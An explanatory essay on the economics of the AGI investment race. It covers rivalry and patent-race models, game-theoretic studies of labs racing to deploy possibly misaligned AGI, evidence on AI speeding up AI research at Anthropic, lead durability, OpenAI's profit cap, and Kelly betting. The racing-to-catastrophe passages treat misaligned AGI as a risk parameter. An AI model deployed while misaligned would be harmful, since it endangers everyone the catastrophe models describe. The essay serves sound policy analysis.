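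David Cahn describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as caught in a cycle in which one company's spending increase prompts another's. This contradicts the best replies in the raffle, unless rivals' spending does more than buy tickets. Cahn says it also uses up land, power and labour. His 20VC interview, *Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question* (2024), covers why cloud companies have to act.

Scarcity mainly affects when firms spend. Suppose a firm could save $10 billion by waiting a year to build a data centre, because the equipment will have improved. If no rival wants the site's power connection, the firm should wait. But if there is a one-in-four chance that a rival will take the connection first, and losing it would cost the firm $60 billion, waiting has an expected cost of $15 billion, more than it saves, so the firm should build now. Smaller companies may feel this pressure most,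 since the largest firms could buy up the available generators and cooling systems.

Thresholds can also make budgets rise together, up to a point. For example, a lab might have no chance of winning unless it spends at least half as much as the leader, and a one-in-five chance if it does. If the prize is $1 trillion, that chance is worth $200 billion. The lab should keep spending half as much as the leader until the leader's budget reaches $400 billion, and then drop out.

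Cahn also suggests that overbuilding may be a rational defence, because only companies that can absorb large write-offs can afford to compete. The raffle shows how this could work if one firm can commit first. With five equal firms, the first to commit should spend about $438 billion, compared with $160 billion if all five choose at once. The other four respond by cutting their budgets to $109 billion each. The first firm's expected gain rises from $40 billion to about $63 billion, while each rival's falls to about $16 billion. This works only if the rivals believe the first firm can't back out. Long contracts, such as Alphabet's purchase commitments, help convince them.

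The largest firms have made it easier for their suppliers to expand too. According to Cahn's *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, these companies are taking on as much as they can of the risk that demand for AI disappoints. A supplier with a firm order has less reason to hold back on expanding than one that must guess how many people will pay for AI.

Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy an AI system that may be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may instead wait to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk itself.

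### Patent races

The raffle leaves out timing. In the patent-race models of Glenn Loury (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980), spending also brings the discovery forward. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes this early work as relating market structure to the speed of research through a single investment choice.

In Loury's model, each firm invests once, at the start, and the amount sets its yearly rate of discovery. The discovery date is random, and the first firm to succeed takes the prize. A simplified version uses the same pot, now worth $1 trillion on the day a firm wins it. Each $40 billion of investment buys a discovery rate of 10% a year, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. A firm's chance of being first is again its share of total spending.

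Five competing firms would invest about $154 billion each, or $770 billion in total, and wait about six months on average for the discovery. If they acted as one, they would invest only $160 billion in total and wait two and a half years on average. Competition therefore adds $610 billion in spending, but the earlier discovery raises the present value of the prize by only about $150 billion, so the firms overspend by roughly $460 billion. They do so because each firm counts the whole benefit of improving its own chance of winning and ignores that most of this gain comes at its rivals' expense. The public might still prefer the faster race, because customers would get the benefits sooner.

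Whether rivalry makes each firm spend more depends partly on when firms pay for their research. In Loury's model, firms commit the money at the start, and extra rivals reduce each firm's investment, as they do in the raffle. In Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 model, firms pay year by year and stop as soon as somebody wins, and extra rivals make each firm spend at a faster rate. An intense race will probably end soon, so a firm that steps up its research won't have to keep paying for long. This pattern fits salaries and electricity well but fits data centres poorly, because the firm has already paid for most of the building and equipment by the time anybody wins.

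### Racing for a dangerous prize

Several recent models add the possibility that AGI causes a catastrophe. They focus on how fast and how carefully firms would develop it, with firms' budgets either secondary or left out.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

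Dziuda explained in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Such a firm can only choose between racing and standing aside while others race, even if it would prefer that nobody build AGI. Racing therefore doesn't show that the firm expects AGI to be worth having, and it doesn't necessarily show a high *p* either. A lower *p* reduces the expected prize and the expected danger together, so it may not change how a firm divides resources it already has.

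David Tan works through a starker case in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*. Either of the two players can pay a cost *I* to deploy AGI, which is aligned with probability *a* and otherwise costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- for the player who deploys first: *a* × *V* − (1 − *a*) × *D* − *I*
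- for the other player: −(1 − *a*) × *D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I* / *a*. But deploying first has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *a*) × *D*] / *a*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the suicide region.

With a cost of $200 billion, a 90% chance of alignment and a catastrophe that would cost each player $30 trillion (*D*), the region covers prizes from $222 billion to about $3.6 trillion. A larger *D* widens the region. If the prize is $2 trillion, the player who deploys first has an expected loss of $1.4 trillion, compared with $3 trillion for the follower. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If that player put the rival's chance of alignment at only 85%, it would gain another $1.5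 trillion by going first, and would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value.

The follower's $3 trillion loss is the weak point, because it assumes that the rival will deploy if this player doesn't. If both held back, neither would lose anything, and neither would want to deploy alone for a $2 trillion prize. Tan makes this assumption because he is modelling a race already under way. He contrasts his model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misalignment exceeds the gain from moving first. Tan's players may deploy at a negative expected value, but their behaviour can't reveal their *p*, because the model starts when AGI is ready to deploy.

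In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study whether a firm can rely on its rival to stop improving its technology. They begin with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In the model, two firms keep improving their technology until they choose to stop. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that permanently ends all profits, while using existing technology is safe.

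In one example, a disaster would strike after one period on average if the firms kept racing. Stopping together is worth 10 periods of current profit to each firm, and racing forever is worth about 1.2. A firm that stops while its rival never notices gets about 0.7. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at once. Racing forever can be self-sustaining only if a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to notice that its rival has stopped. Disaster is likely within one or two periods of racing, so slow monitoring alone seems unlikely to cause such a race.

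Distrust is a more plausible cause of a race to disaster. In a second version of the model, some firms never stop, whatever their rivals do. With the same numbers, the race can persist even if firms learn of each other's actions instantly, as long as each thinks there is less than about a 5% chance that its rival is willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster monitoring can make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

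Racing always has a positive value in this model because profits are positive until a disaster occurs. But in the example, racing is worth less than an eighth of what the firms would get by stopping together. The profits come from technology the firms already have, so there is no *p* to infer.

A firm's position in the race also matters. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The follower races because it is behind, so its speed is not a sign of confidence.

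In Gan's calibration, two labs would each put 11% of their computing power into research, three would put in 50%, and four would reach the 95% limit. In the raffle, by contrast, extra rivals reduce each firm's spending. One reason for the difference is that research in Gan's model costs a lab no money, and moving computing power away from customers doesn't reduce its payoff. Another is that each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger as the number of labs grows. If each lab's research carries a fixed amount of danger instead, extra labs can reduce each one's research.

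A lab that slows down alone may not persuade the others to follow. With three labs and Gan's assumed prize, the others don't respond to a small cut by one lab, as in the raffle with two firms. If one lab almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed to the same level. Gan finds that the response depends on how large the prize is relative to the value that every surviving lab keeps. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is more hopeful, according to UChicago Harris's account, because rivals should slow down when one firm makes a convincing commitment to safety.

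Gan's model assumes that AGI will arrive, so its result doesn't depend on how confident a lab is about that. In the model, computing power doubles every six months without any lab deciding to buy more. A catastrophe reduces a lab's payoff to zero but never below it, so the model can't show whether real labs would keep racing at an expected loss.

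## Would the first firm to build AGI keep most of the value?

The running example gives the winner a prize of $20 trillion. That figure combines a guess about how much value AGI would create with a guess about who would end up with it:

*V* = *W* × *s*

*W* is the present value of everything AGI brings to anyone, and *s* is the share the winner keeps as profit, so the winner's prize is *sW*. A $20 trillion prize could be 20% of $100 trillion or 2% of $1,000 trillion.

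The examples below use $100 trillion for *W*. That is the present value, at a discount rate of 10%, of benefits of $10 trillion a year for ever. Annual benefits of $10 trillion are less than a tenth of current world output, which is modest for a technology that could do most intellectual work.

A larger *W* may go with a smaller *s*. If AGI could do an accountant's work for a few dollars and several firms sold it, accounting would become very cheap. Businesses would gain a great deal, but they would pay the AGI firms much less than they used to pay accountants. A larger *W* would also attract more competitors and more interest from governments.

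### How long would the lead have to last?

Suppose the winner keeps a fifth of AGI's benefits while it is ahead and nothing once rivals catch up. If a firm spends $200 billion and has a one-in-five chance of winning, the break-even *p* depends heavily on how long the lead lasts.

| Lead lasts | Prize (*V*) | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | $0.26 trillion | never pays |
| One year | $1.8 trillion | 55% |
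| Five years | $7.6 trillion | 13% |
| Ten years | $12.3 trillion | 8% |
| For ever | $20 trillion | 5% |

Even a firm that was certain to build AGI would need a lead of about six and a half months to recover its $200 billion on average. These figures assume that the benefits arrive evenly from the first day. If they started small and grew, a short lead would be worth even less.

### How a short lead could become a lasting one

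Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, describes asking current and former OpenAI staff about ordinary business worries, such as high costs and rivals with similar products. They replied that none of this mattered, because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith explains that some people in the field use "AGI" to mean a godlike superintelligence that appears suddenly, and believe that the firm that builds it even one day before its rivals wins everything permanently.

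To keep most of the value, the first firm would need much more than AGI in the sense used here. An AI that matches a good accountant doesn't stop a competitor from releasing another one a month later. The first firm would have to gain an advantage during that month that the competitor couldn't undo.

The most serious candidate is AI that speeds up AI research, which Pichai mentioned. Labs often use new models in their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The leader can therefore have its best research tool to itself for a while.

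Suppose a lab gets an AI that makes its research ten times as fast, and its closest rival reaches the same point seven weeks later. During those seven weeks, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 70 weeks at the old pace. Once the rival speeds up too, it is still only seven weeks behind on the calendar, although that gap now contains more than a year of research at the old pace.

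To keep its lead, the winner would have to use its temporary advantage to secure something its rivals need. Computing power is an obvious target, because once AI can do research, a firm with more chips in effect has more researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. It also describes a financial loop, in which better AI brings in money that pays for more chips and data, and considers it self-evident that this loop is already operating within firms.

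Data centres are also becoming harder to build in some places. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to an *Economist* report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that continues, firms that already have data centres will have an advantage over those that still need to build them.

Scale could help a leader too. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. If training costs $20 billion a year, a firm with a billion customers needs $20 from each to cover it, while a firm with 100 million needs $200. The larger firm can therefore charge a price too low to cover the smaller firm's costs.

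Customers may also find it hard to leave. A company that has connected an AI system to its payroll, given it years of records and trained its staff to use it would lose money and time by switching. A rival's system would have to be better by enough to make up for that loss. But AGI could weaken this lock-in as well, since the rival's AGI could move the records and rebuild the connections.

### How strong is the research loop today?

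Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests. Their condition multiplies three responses:

- how much faster algorithms improve when labs put more effort into research
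- how much a more capable AI adds to that research effort
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three responses is greater than one: the response of algorithms to research, of capability to algorithms, and of research productivity to capability. If the product is less than one, the acceleration fades unless something else sustains it. Historical data suggest that the first response is about 1 and that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the capability index by about 4.5 points. The acceleration would then sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

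The paper's rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

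That is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. In a research note for METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, two of the researchers who wrote the paper called the calibration very loose and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

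The share of research that AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

METR tried to measure the speed directly by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It also judged that AI by itself couldn't yet make highly significant contributions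 to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

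METR's result doesn't show that the loop has crossed the 15% threshold, because Anthropic's computing power and staff were also growing. Some of the survey answers do suggest that it has. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If their research productivity really had doubled, the loop would have crossed the threshold only if the new model scored no more than about five points above Mythos 5.

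But a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, so either this waiting slows progress a great deal or the employees overestimate their gains.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several reasons it might not compound. AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others, and some of those have little room left for improvement. For example, software that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. A leader that ran into such limits would slow down, giving its rivals time to catch up.

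The loop could also improve AI mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. A lab might then have an enormous and lasting lead in AI research but not much more to sell to hospitals or law firms, so *W* would be small.

### Reasons to expect the lead to disappear

The leading AI model has changed often so far, according to public data. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times by June 2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes Epoch's analysis). This counts models, so a firm that replaces its own leading model adds to the total. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At that rate, a lab leads for roughly three or four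 months, which is still too short to recover the $200 billion in the example above.

Customers don't all leave on the day a better model appears, so these figures understate how long a leader can earn money. But customers also have cheaper alternatives, including open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points on Epoch's index since January 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch put the lag at three months, so it has grown slightly.

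An open model limits what the leader can charge. Suppose the best model is worth $1,000 to a business, while an open model from four months ago is worth $900 and costs $50 to run. The business gains $850 from the open model, so it will pay at most $150 for the best one and will keep at least $850 of the value either way.

In June 2026, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI boom, argued that the industry will end up looking like the airlines (summarised in Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). Marcus says the firms are all building more or less the same product, which leads to price wars while their costs stay high. Airlines have small margins, strong competition and high expenses, and they depend on outside suppliers for equipment. They also illustrate a large *W* with a small *s*, since air travel is very valuable to passengers even when it earns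 airlines very little.

Ma adds some evidence that customers can switch. More American companies are using cheap Chinese open models, and Microsoft was considering one from DeepSeek for its Copilot Cowork assistant. But Marcus's forecast concerns today's language models, which he considers unreliable, and he allows that some other form of AI might be worth the investment. His comparison is therefore a better guide to profits from chatbots than from AGI.

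### What past turnover can't settle

Labs overtook one another between 2024 and 2026, when AI was only starting to contribute much to research. If AI's improvement of AI became self-sustaining, the same lag in time could become a much larger gap in capability. A four-month lag equals about eight points on Epoch's index at the recent pace, but it would equal 80 if progress were ten times as fast. An open model 80 points behind might put little pressure on the leader's prices.

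Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, points out that public models alone could support the view that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that view much harder to defend. A lab could pull ahead internally while the lead in public rankings kept changing.

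Early changes of leader also don't rule out a lasting winner later. Smith mentions Yahoo, which led the early internet, and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia, which lost the smartphone market. But after Yahoo declined, Google took over search and has dominated it for two decades.

The first firm to automate AI research might not keep its lead. Other labs could still automate their own research, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If ideas spread between labs, followers could also progress faster than the leader did. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the information was commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A lead that depends on such secrets could end if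 an employee took them to another lab.

Comparing labs' unreleased models over time would provide better evidence. If the gap between them grew when measured in months as well as in points, a lasting lead would look more likely. METR has examined only Anthropic in this way.

### Who else would take a share?

Customers usually get most of the benefit of a new technology. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Their share started at about 7% and shrank by around 20% a year as others copied them.

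If a winner of the AGI race started with 20% of the value and its share shrank at the same rate, it would keep about 6.7% overall. The prize would be $6.7 trillion and the break-even *p* would be 15%. Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy, and a firm with an innovation that nobody could copy would earn much more. But present-day AI seems to fit the general pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than the firms receive in revenue.

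Chip suppliers and chip owners could take part of what is left. In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, Sergey imagines a future company that invents AGI but has to buy all its AI chips from others, and he expects the inventor to capture most of the value. That seems right if one firm has AGI and thousands of firms own chips. But if chips were scarce and five firms with AGI had to bid against each other for them, chip owners would collect much of the profit.

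This possibility favors hyperscalers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which could lose the race to AGI and still make large profits by renting computing power to the winner. It is worse for a lab that rents most of its computers, because even if the lab won, it might have to pay much of its gains to the companies that own them.

Governments can also take a share. An ordinary profits tax may have little effect on the break-even *p*. If the firm can deduct its whole $200 billion from other taxable profits, a 21% tax reduces both the prize and the cost by 21%. A special tax on AGI profits, introduced after a firm had won, would not refund any of the cost. If it took half the prize, it would double the break-even *p* from 5% to 10%. A 50% chance that the government would seize everything without compensation would have the same effect.

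Governments have forced successful firms to share before. A 1956 antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, mostly without royalties. Seizure is harder in the United States. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Governments can also reduce the payoff without taking any money. Ma reports that the Trump administration has limited access to the most advanced American models, which could push Anthropic's customers towards other suppliers.

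A firm would need data centres, electricity and permits before it could become too powerful for any government to tax or regulate, as some people imagine the winner would be. A government that saw the danger could withhold them. An investor who relies on the winner escaping government control is therefore betting that the firm will build AGI and that the government will fail to stop it in time.

### OpenAI's profit cap

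When OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the company, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

At that limit, a $200 billion investment could return at most $20 trillion, the prize in the running example. To break even on average with returns capped at 100 times the investment, an investor must believe there is at least a 1% chance of some payoff. With a cap of 20 times, the minimum would be 5%. The payoff could come from a successful chatbot instead of AGI.

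In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many strong AGI companies. That October, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated social purpose, and investors received uncapped ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation also got the right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

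Altman, who heads a leading lab, explained removing the cap by saying he did not expect a single winner. He also had a financial reason to remove it, because SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on a new structure.

Removing OpenAI's cap on investors' returns matters most if the company becomes extraordinarily valuable. Suppose investors had put in $200 billion under a cap of 100 times their investment, and the company ended up worth $50 trillion. They would have kept $20 trillion, leaving $30 trillion for the non-profit. A 26% stake would give the non-profit only $13 trillion, before any extra shares, so removing the cap increased what private shareholders could gain from winning outright. If the company were worth only $5 trillion, the cap would leave the non-profit with nothing, while the stake would give it $1.3 trillion.

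### Three possible prizes

The arguments about leads and shares suggest three possible markets. One firm might win and keep a fifth of the value. Five leading firms might split the market, with competition reducing their combined share of the value to a tenth. Or competition might remove most of the profit, leaving the same five firms with 2.2% of the value between them, as in Nordhaus's estimate. The table uses a *W* of $100 trillion and an outlay of $200 billion in each case.

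| Market after AGI | Firms keep in total | One firm receives | Its chance of receiving it, given AGI | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner takes all | $20 trillion | $20 trillion | 20% | 5% |
| Five leaders share | $10 trillion | $2 trillion | 100% | 10% |
| Competition removes most of the profit | $2.2 trillion | $440 billion | 100% | 45% |

The break-even *p* rises from 5% to 10% because the five leaders compete on price and give half of the $20 trillion profit to their customers. If they kept the full $20 trillion and split it equally, each would get $4 trillion and the break-even *p* would still be 5%. If their combined share fell below 1%, even certain AGI would not justify the spending.

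A large enough *W* can make up for a small share. If AGI were worth a quadrillion dollars, 2.2% would be $22 trillion, or $4.4 trillion for each of the five firms, and the break-even *p* would be about 4.5%. Someone who expects fierce competition can still defend heavy spending at low odds, but only with a much higher estimate of AGI's value.

A firm that doesn't know which market to expect can average the payoffs, weighted by probability. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that one winner takes all and a 90% chance that competition removes most of the profit. If it builds AGI, the first possibility adds $400 billion to the expected value and the second adds $396 billion, so its break-even *p* is 25%. If the firm ruled out a monopoly, which provides about half of the expected value, its break-even *p* would go back up to 45%.

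If AGI becomes cheap and widely available, Alphabet might lose much of its search business without any rival making a fortune from taking it. Spending to win the race would protect Alphabet's existing profits only if winning let it offer something its competitors couldn't.

The three markets also carry very different risks. At the break-even *p*, a firm in the winner-take-all market has a 1% chance of getting anything back. When five leaders share, it has a 10% chance of a much smaller payoff. Both bets have the same expected value.

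## Should a firm stake so much on an unlikely prize?

A firm that cared only about expected value would be indifferent between a 1% chance of $20 trillion and a 10% chance of $2 trillion. Most people would prefer the 10% chance, especially if either bet cost $200 billion and they could play only once. Whether a firm should share that preference depends largely on who bears the loss.

### What diversified owners want

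Shareholders usually own shares in many companies. Suppose an investor holds equal stakes in 1,000 firms, and each firm spends 5% of its value on a separate gamble with a 1% chance of paying back 200 times the outlay. Nearly every firm will lose what it spent, but the investor can expect about ten wins, which together return twice what all the gambles cost, and will lose overall only about 3% of the time. A firm that refused the gamble would give up a good bet to avoid a loss its owners would hardly notice. Limited liability also makes shareholders more willing to accept such risks, because they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and lenders bear part of any larger failure.

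The investor is safe only because the gambles are independent, whereas the hyperscalers' bets on AGI all fail together if AGI doesn't arrive. In the raffle with five equal firms, owning all five would raise the chance of a payoff only from 1% to 5%, which is the chance that any of them wins.

Someone who owned all five firms would also want them to spend far less, because most of the $800 billion they spend between them gains the group nothing. Diversified ownership therefore gives a firm good reason to ignore its own risk, but little reason to spend money taking the prize from another firm in the same portfolio.

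### How drug companies and venture investors live with failure

Drug companies invest in compounds that will probably fail. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, collected published figures going back to 1963 and found that 80–91% of the drugs entering clinical trials never reached the market. Several of these researchers belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, and they use the failures to argue for other methods. But *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* reports a similar result from an industry analysis of 7,455 development programmes from 2006 to 2015, of which 9.6% won approval.

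Successful drugs have to pay for the failures as well as their own development. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, which covers 20 large drug companies, puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $2.67 billion in 2025, including the cost of failures. Other estimates range from $318 million to $2.8 billion, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Deloitte expects about 9% of the products in late-stage development to bring in around 70% of peak sales, after adjusting for the risk of failure.

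Even a large portfolio may depend on one or two drugs. Deloitte forecasts an average return of 7.0% a year on the companies' late-stage products, but the median company's return is 4.0%, and more than three-quarters of the companies fall below the average. Without the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the average would be 2.9%. At a discount rate of 10%, most of these portfolios would lose money. The drug industry is therefore better evidence that firms accept long odds than that shareholders profit when they do.

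Venture capital returns are more uneven still. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) fits early-stage returns with a power law, a curve on which very large returns are rare but not negligible. About two-thirds of investments on that curve lose money, and 3% return more than ten times the stake. If returns are capped at 1,000 times the stake, roughly the most that venture investors have seen in recent decades, those 3% bring in more than half of all the money returned. Lowering the cap to 50 times would cut the average return from about 2.6 times the stake to 1.9. The curve understates losses, since its worst outcome is 35 cents on the dollar and most losing investments actually return close to nothing.

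Venture investors may not be good at picking winners. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026) studied 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors, comparing each investor's portfolio with random picks from the same year, industry and region. Very successful portfolios were no more common among real investors than random ones, and even the best investors did no better than the luckiest random pickers. In about 18% of the real portfolios, no company raised another round within three years. Knicker and colleagues had no data on profits, so they measured success by how much a start-up raised in its next round compared with the last. If the result also holds for profits, venture investors rely mainly on making many bets, which a firm with one enormous bet can't do.

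Venture investors also start small. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* that nobody can know a start-up's chances until someone has invested in it. They recount that Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, which would be 5% of a $250 million fund.

### Is an AI build-out one drug or a whole portfolio?

At Deloitte's average cost per drug, Alphabet's capex for 2026 would be enough to bring roughly 75 drugs to market, with around 700 failures along the way. A drug company with that budget could be confident of some successes, but a firm that enters a single race with a 1% chance of winning will almost certainly get nothing. It would need to enter about 300 separate races to have a 95% chance of winning at least one.

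For ordinary uses of AI, the build-out resembles a portfolio in some ways. The same data centres can serve cloud customers, improve advertising and train many different models, and a few failed models needn't ruin the rest. The AGI part of the spending is closer to a bet on a single drug, because the attempts can all fail for the same reason. A thousand training runs give a lab many chances to find a good method, but all of them will fall short if AGI is decades away.

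An early test of an AI investment is also unusually expensive compared with an early drug trial. Drug companies test a compound on a small group before they pay for a large trial, and only 30.7% of the candidates in the 2006–2015 analysis passed the second of three phases. AI firms can also learn from each model and cut the next year's budget, but they have to order chips and power long before they see the results. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments would be hard to abandon after a disappointing model.

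### How much would a Kelly bettor stake?

Someone who can't spread their money across many bets can still limit the size of each one. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes a bettor's wealth grow fastest in the long run.

Suppose that every dollar staked brings a net gain of *b* dollars if the bet wins, and that the bettor loses the dollar otherwise. To keep things simple, assume at first that the firm is sure to win if AGI comes, so its chance of winning is *p*. If it stakes a fraction *f* of its wealth, a win multiplies that wealth by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets these multiplications build on each other, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm:

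*p* × ln(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

This is greatest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses:

*p* × *b* / (1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the Kelly rule:

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) / *b*

With a *p* of 5% and a *b* of 100, the best stake is 0.05 − 0.95/100, or about 4% of the bettor's wealth.

| Net gain per dollar staked (*b*) | Stake if *p* is 5% | Stake if *p* is 20% | Stake if *p* is 50% |
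|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nothing | 12% | 45% |
| 100 | 4.05% | 19.2% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 19.9% | 49.95% |

The stake never exceeds *p*, however large the prize. A bettor with a *p* of 5% loses 19 times out of 20, and a bigger prize doesn't reduce those losses.

*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) points out that a bettor who maximises expected value, by contrast, stakes as much as the rules allow, even on a bet that is only slightly favourable. In the example, each dollar staked gains $4.05 on average, so this bettor would stake everything and have a 95% chance of losing it all in the first round. Staking 20% each time would also be too much, because over a long series wealth would shrink by about 6% a round, whereas the Kelly stake would make it grow by about 4% a round.

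*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states that, given enough rounds, a Kelly bettor is certain to end up far ahead of anyone using a different strategy. But *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) notes that this result depends on unrealistic assumptions, including an endless series of identical bets, and the race to AGI may happen only once. A firm could still follow the Kelly rule out of caution, since the rule treats each doubling of wealth as equally valuable. Some bettors are even more cautious and stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, a practice that *Optimal Betting* (2025) analyses.

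A Kelly bettor, or anyone more cautious, stakes a smaller fraction of their wealth than their estimated chance of winning. Without rivals, that chance is *p*, so someone who stakes 4% must think *p* is above 4%. With rivals, the chance of winning is *p* × *q*, so the same stake implies a higher *p*. If *q* is one in five, a stake of 4% implies a *p* above 20%.

In the running example, the chance of winning, *p*, is 1% and *b* is 99, so the Kelly stake is zero. The bet only breaks even on average, and a Kelly bettor takes a risk only when the expected profit is positive. If *p* were 2%, the stake would be about 1% of the firm's wealth, and the firm would have to be worth nearly $20 trillion to spend $200 billion.

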